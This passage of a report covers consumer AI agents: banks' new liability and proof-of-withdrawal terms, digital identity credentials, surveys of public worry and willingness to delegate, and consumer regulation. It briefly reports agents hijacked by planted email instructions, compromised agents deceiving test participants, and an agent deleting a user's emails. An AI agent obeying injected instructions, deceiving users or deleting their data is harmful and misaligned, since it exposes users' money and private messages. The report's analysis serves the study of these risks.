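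Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since November 24, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). According to Colliander, the bank doesn't commit to checking the agent's authority or monitoring its transactions, and the customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal, and show it to the bank on request.

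Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to such proof. A spokesperson told the trade newspaper American Banker that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer did everything right and could prove it, but the agent carried on anyway.

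The principle behind these terms predates agents. The Wells Fargo agreement from May already made account owners responsible for what their human representatives did, including transactions "you did not want or intend", unless the law said otherwise. But human representatives have their own logins, and the bank lets owners limit what some of them can do. A customer who shares a password with an agent takes on the same responsibility but can't set those limits.

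Many customers may not realise this. The bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), lists AI tools second among nine changes. It says that requests from these tools "may be treated as if they came directly from you", which is milder than the wording of the agreement. It also says that customers don't need to take any action, although anyone who has given an agent access now needs to plan how they would prove they had removed it. Few of the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study looked at even a short list of permissions, so few bank customers are likely to read the new section.

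An invented example shows how much the misunderstanding can change a customer's estimate of the risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sending $5,000 to the wrong place, with no way to recover it. A customer who thinks the stolen-card rule applies expects to lose an average of 5 cents a year (1/1,000 × $50). If the customer bears the whole loss, the average is $5. Many people would still pay $5 a year for an assistant that saves them hours, but one in every 1,000 would lose $5,000 each year, and might have chosen a read-only connection if they had known they would bear the loss.

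### Blocks, new terms and proof of identity

Companies began blocking outside agents about a week before the Axios story, according to Beliūnas, who lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab among those that have restricted them since mid-October. New terms and warnings followed, and Colliander describes most of them.

| Date in 2026 | Bank | What it did |
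| --- | --- | --- |
| October 27 | JPMorgan Chase | Barred third parties from logging in with customers' details, and made customers who let an outside AI in anyway bear all losses |
| October 27 | Bank of America | Warned customers not to give agents their logins |
| Week of November 16 | Citi | Made customers liable even if the AI tool leaks their login or someone hacks it |
| Week of November 16 | PNC | Changed its terms on agents |
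| By November 23 | Citizens | Emailed customers a similar message |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo | Brought in its rules on responsibility and proof, and reserved the right to block tools |

By the time OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers, a new user at a large American bank could easily break the bank's rules by using a password to connect an agent. Mills reports that banks are also planning for the worst, including how to secure accounts quickly and restore customers' access afterwards.

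A more lasting answer would let an agent prove whom it works for. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards. In Daly (2026), *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, he supports limiting or blocking agents until they have verifiable digital credentials. The Alliance is working with three other standards bodies on a system that would let people hold digital versions of documents such as driving licences. An agent could then point to a signed record of who authorized it, for which actions and within which limits, and the bank could check each request against that record.

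This was still unfinished in late October, and the United States was badly placed to use it. Sweden and Norway have digital identities that banks accept, and the European Union has told its members to issue digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, though the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. In the United States, digital identity is up to the states, and only some offer digital driving licences. Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with the licences.

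Proof of identity would let banks tell an agent from a customer. It would do less to prevent hijacking, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction still holds a genuine credential. The limits in the record would help more against hijacking. If they allow the agent to pay only the electricity company, a payment on an attacker's invoice would fail.

Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association of auditors and security managers, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls on an agent whenever it updates the model, connects a new tool or gives the agent a broader mandate. Ordinary customers have no auditor to do this for them. They may share a password with an agent they consider too clumsy to do much, then let it keep that access as the provider switches to better models.

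### Whom the restrictions protect

The banks argue that they are protecting customers. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in any outside agent is too risky for clients as well as the bank, according to Dunya News. This is a strong argument given what the banks can currently see. If a bank can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's, any rule that lets in the customer's agent with a password also lets in the thief's. Blocking agents also stops honest mistakes before money moves, and it protects customers who have never heard of prompt injection.

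But the banks also have money at stake. They hold large deposits on which they pay little interest, and an agent could find the best rate and move the money. For example, a customer with $20,000 earning 0.5% gets $100 a year, but would get $800 at 4%. The bank would have to raise its rate to keep the deposit or replace it with more expensive funds. Wurster said Schwab's reason for blocking was that it wanted "control over authentication and the experience", and control over the experience isn't about security.

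The banks are also building their own agents. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that they are shutting outside agents out while they do so. Colliander, citing a TechCrunch report, notes that Citi's new liability terms don't cover its own agents. A bank can defend that difference because it can test its own agent and limit what the agent does. But the difference also gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's agent, regardless of which agent is better.

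Read-only access suits both purposes, since it prevents an outside agent from losing the customer's money or moving it to a competitor. The banks' motives would become clearer if they had a safe way to let agents pay and still refused it, but there are signs that they might accept one. Executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground, and Beliūnas says that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official route for Meta's.

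The liability terms are harder to justify as protection, because they don't stop any payments. They could give customers a reason to be more careful, which Herley thought was missing when banks repaid victims of online fraud. But that only works if customers know about the terms and can judge the risk. Customers can't tell how easily an agent can be hijacked, and under Citi's terms they would pay even when the AI company's security had failed. A bank could reply that it can't judge an agent's security either, and that the customer at least chose the agent. The company that makes the agent knows the most about its weaknesses, but it isn't a party to the contract between the bank and the customer.

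Regulators seem to be treating the two measures differently. In October, Beliūnas wrote that regulators were backing the blocks. By early December, they were looking at whether the banks' liability policies were unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Under Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan Chase's terms, customers are responsible only as far as the law allows, so a ruling that agents fall outside Regulation E's exception could shift some of these losses back to the banks.

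## What surveys show about public worry and the safeguards people want

Surveys can provide some information that interviews and news reports lack, because pollsters can question thousands of people chosen to resemble the whole population. But most pollsters ask about AI in general, and few ask about agents.

### Is the public less worried than the experts?

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts had written or presented work for AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means "extremely" or "very" concerned.

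| | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting wrong information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

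The public was far more pessimistic than the experts about AI as a whole, and about as worried as they were about wrong information and bias. These results would count strongly against a perception lag if the lag meant too little worry, but a person can be sure that AI is bad for the country without knowing that an agent may follow an instruction in a stranger's email.

The comparison is also a poor test of whether users' judgments lag behind what agents can do, because the experts were AI researchers, not security engineers. Someone who works on medical images may know little about prompt injection. Where the experts worked may also have affected their views, since 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

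The Pew Research Center's 2026 surveys covered only the public. In June, 52% of 3,488 adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise had happened by August 2024. General worry hardly moved after that, even as agents became consumer products, which suggests that it doesn't track what agents can do.

People answering such questions may not be thinking of agents. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents. People who think first of chatbots may still know about agents, and the survey came before Muse and Dots. But 71% in the same survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and probably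 few of them were thinking of an assistant with access to their inbox.

### Which questions could detect a lag

General worry, beliefs about capability and beliefs about authority call for different questions, and pollsters have mostly asked about the first.

YouGov, a polling company, came closest to asking about capability when it surveyed 1,126 US citizens in June 2026. Among those with jobs, 70% said AI definitely or probably couldn't do their job as well as they could, and 23% said it could. When asked about most other people's jobs, 56% said it couldn't and 29% said it could. People may see difficulties in their own work that outsiders miss, or they may flatter themselves. Nobody has measured how well AI can do each of these jobs, so the result can't show whether workers underrate it.

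Questions about trust are even harder to interpret. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Some might refuse because AI makes mistakes, and they would have reason to change their minds when a better model came out. Others might believe a machine shouldn't have that power over people, however accurate it is.

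A proper test of how well people judge agents' capability would use a question with a known answer. For example, pollsters could ask people to estimate how many freelance projects in 100 the best agent completes to a professional standard, compare their estimates with the Remote Labor Index, and repeat the question as the index rises.

The largest gap in the survey evidence concerns what users believe their agents have the authority to do. None of the national surveys discussed here compares what people who have connected an agent think it can open, change or send with the agent's actual settings. Without that comparison, nobody can say what share of users misjudge their agent's access, or whether that share is growing. The claim that ordinary users overlook access is therefore still based on interviews and small experiments.

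| Belief | Example of a question | Can it show a lag? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General worry | Are you more concerned or excited about AI? | No, because no answer is correct |
| Capability | Could AI do your job as well as you can? | Only if someone has measured the true answer |
| Authority | Can your assistant delete your email? | Yes, if researchers check the settings |

### How many people use an agent

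Estimates of how many US adults use AI agents vary widely. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. In it, 68% said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI.

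Other surveys help explain the difference. NORC surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans on April 7, 2026.

| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported by Rijo, September 2026 | Use agentic AI | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Use a chatbot several times a week or more | 34% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Use AI for personal activities at least weekly | 37% |
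| YouGov, April 2026 | Use any AI tool weekly | 48% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Interact with any AI several times a week or more | 66% |
| SEON, November 2026 | Use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task | 68% |

Only 49% of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots. Use has grown since then, but it is hard to believe that more people used agents every week in November than used any chatbot in February. SEON's figure is close to the share who told Pew they often interacted with AI of any kind. Many of SEON's respondents probably counted chatbots, voice assistants or other AI as agents.

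This is also weak evidence about how people picture agents. If the word "agent" includes a chatbot that suggests recipes, a person can use agents every week for years without giving one access to an account.

### Letting an agent spend money

SEON's other main result has better independent support. Half of its respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested. In YouGov's April survey, 56% wouldn't let an AI agent shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every purchase.

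But the share of people willing to give up that approval depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Gartner's *Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) describes a January survey of 322 US consumers. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, reports a survey by the payments company Visa, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports one by the marketing agency Croud.

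| Survey | What people would allow | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | Spending more than $25 without approval | 10% |
| Gartner | AI making the purchase decision, in the most favoured product categories | 11% |
| Visa | Spending without limits, on its own | 27% |
| Croud | Buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

Croud's figure is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that 80% of respondents would either refuse to let an agent shop or require approval each time. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months. Croud counted anyone who would let AI buy something, whereas YouGov asked people to name an amount. People can easily agree to an unspecified purchase because it could be something as small as toothpaste.

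Questions about "trust" can produce even larger figures. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a report by the consulting firm Accenture in which 74% of respondents trusted a personal agent more than their best friend. Only about one in ten let agents complete transactions without their approval, so trust in this abstract sense is a poor guide to which permissions people will grant.

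People with more experience of AI are more willing to delegate to it. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, found that experience helped predict who was ready to hand over control, and that people handed it over one step at a time. Regular users may have learned that AI is better than others think, or they may have liked it from the start.

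Willingness also does not show that a person knows the risks. In SEON's survey, 61% of baby boomers had little or no confidence that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or access was legitimate, compared with 28% of millennials. The boomers may have judged their abilities more accurately. When compromised agents deceived 303 people, most of them felt able to spot problems, but confidence did not help them notice the deception.

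### When worry and behaviour part

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports what chatbot users said they had allowed. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of these completed the main survey. The figures on risky behaviour describe only those 906 regular users.

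| | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the chatbot access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Gave it access to email | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Shared material they hadn't created themselves | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Gave program access and shared such material | 12.0% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most worrying, because it combines exposure to prompt injection with a way for the chatbot to act on injected instructions. It covers 72 people at work and 63 in leisure time. Because some people may be in both groups, the total is between 8% and 15% of regular users, or roughly 3% to 5% of all UK adults. However, Grosse and Ebert note that actual attacks seemed rare.

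The survey also asked whether companies can use what people type to improve their models. They can, but 53.8% of regular users didn't know whether this was possible, and another 10.5% thought it didn't happen. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

Grosse and Ebert then tested whether people's concern about security and privacy predicted how they used chatbots. At work, one measure of concern helped predict who regularly removed sensitive details from what they entered. But the only factor that predicted who gave the chatbot access to other programs at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots. No factor reliably predicted who gave this access in their leisure time.

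Worried people thus seem to have been more careful about what they typed into chatbots than about what they connected to them. That fits the idea that users think of privacy as what they tell a chatbot and overlook what it can retrieve on its own. The evidence is modest, though, because a test that finds no relationship may have missed a weak one. Also, in 2024 people mostly connected office programs, calendars and email, and the chatbots were much less capable than today's agents.

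Researchers call the mismatch between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour the "privacy paradox". In a 2007 study, Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people which personal details they would give to a company. When someone posing as a market researcher later asked for those details, people gave more than they had said they would. One interpretation is that people care less about privacy than they claim.

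The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people's attitudes to privacy don't conflict with their decisions to share data. Their attitudes concern the value of privacy in general, while each decision weighs a particular risk against a particular benefit. A person who values privacy can therefore reasonably let an assistant see their calendar. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow proposed the idea of "digital resignation" in 2019, in which people want control over their data but stop trying to get it because they feel they can't.

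A third explanation is that people connect an inbox without knowing that it exposes their other accounts. They may still sincerely care about privacy. The three explanations call for different remedies, because information would help someone who doesn't know the risk but not someone who has weighed it or given up.

In other cases, behaviour follows worry. King's College London reports that over 40% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 were limiting their use of AI. In Pew's February survey, 54% of Americans who didn't use chatbots gave concern about their personal information as a major reason. Chain Store Age reports surveys by the logistics company Radial in which 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it. The gap suggests caution, though some people may not have had the chance to order this way.

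### The safeguards people ask for

Radial also asked what people would need before letting an assistant buy things. The most common answer was approval before any purchase (53%), followed by strong privacy protections (46%), a human representative if something went wrong (42%), two-factor authentication for every transaction (41%), and the ability to review or cancel purchases without penalty (39%).

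Half of SEON's respondents said human support would increase their trust, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, and 39% chose strong identity verification. Almost a quarter said that nothing would increase it. PYMNTS (2026) likewise found that trust rises when users can approve actions, reverse them and call in a person.

These safeguards suit someone who fears a wrong order or a false charge, but they do less to stop a stranger's email from making the assistant forward private messages. The table compares them with two limits that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for an agent with access to an inbox.

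| Safeguard | Popular in these surveys? | Against a clumsy agent | Against a planted instruction in an email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before a purchase | Yes | Catches a wrong order, if the user reads the request | Can stop a payment, but doesn't cover forwarded mail |
| Reversing mistakes | Yes | Can restore a file or refund an order | Can't recall leaked mail |
| Human support | Yes | Helps to sort out the damage | Helps once the user has noticed |
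| Reading mail only from trusted senders | No figure | Little effect | Keeps most planted instructions out |
| Sending mail only to approved recipients | No figure | Prevents some misdirected messages | Blocks an obvious way to send data out |

Both lists include approval, but Radial's respondents wanted it for every purchase, while experts would reserve it for a few serious actions to avoid approval fatigue.

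A spending limit also belongs on both lists, provided the bank or payment service enforces it. But even an enforced limit of zero wouldn't have saved Summer Yue's emails, because deleting them didn't require spending money.

Records of what an agent has done don't appear among the safeguards in these surveys, although the people Peng and Li interviewed wanted them. This may be because respondents typically choose from a list written by a company, and a company that sells deliveries or fraud checks will naturally ask about purchases. So the surveys don't show that the public rejects limits on access.

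Surveys suggest that people guard their money more carefully than the access that could expose it. Only 15% of SEON's respondents would share financial information with an agent, while 34% would give it access to their calendar. In YouGov's June survey, 28% would let AI handle their phone calls and messages, including replies, without human oversight. That is nearly three times the share in the April survey who would let an agent spend more than $25 without approval, though the ratio is rough because the questions differ. Access to messages can make it possible to get into other accounts, so it may put far more than $25 at risk.

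Of SEON's respondents who gave an opinion, 65% said the company behind an agent should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction the agent completes, and 14% said the user should. The new terms at several large American banks make the customer largely responsible for such losses, so many people who connect an agent to their account probably expect someone else to cover them.

### What regulators have done

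Many people want rules but doubt that they will work. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Britain, 89% of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, supported an independent AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions, according to TechRound.

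Regulators have so far relied mainly on existing consumer law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published two documents on agents on March 9, 2026. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. The law firm Ashurst adds in its summary, *Free agent?*, that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, whether a person or an AI system broke the rules.

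That guidance helps a customer whose refund request goes to a shop's agent, but it doesn't cover a personal agent that pays the wrong bill. The CMA's other document, *Agentic AI and consumers*, discusses more broadly how agents could affect people's lives, but it is research and sets no new rules.

US state attorneys general have used consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has begun investigating leading AI developers, including Anthropic. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October 2026 that the agency planned to seek testimony from the developers' executives.

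Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC also considers companies liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do. Two years earlier, Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. The newer position is closer to what SEON's respondents wanted, although it doesn't by itself entitle someone to a refund when their own agent makes a mistake.

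Little documented evidence suggests that public demand or a particular accident led to these measures. The law firm TLT traces the CMA's documents to a call for views that British regulators held at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails. Another firm, Linklaters, attributes the choice of research and guidance to the technology's newness and uncertain development. Consumer groups are pressing for more. In October 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warned that companies behind agents gain more data, trust and access while taking less responsibility. TechRound contrasts the 89% who want an independent regulator with the slow progress of AI legislation in Britain.
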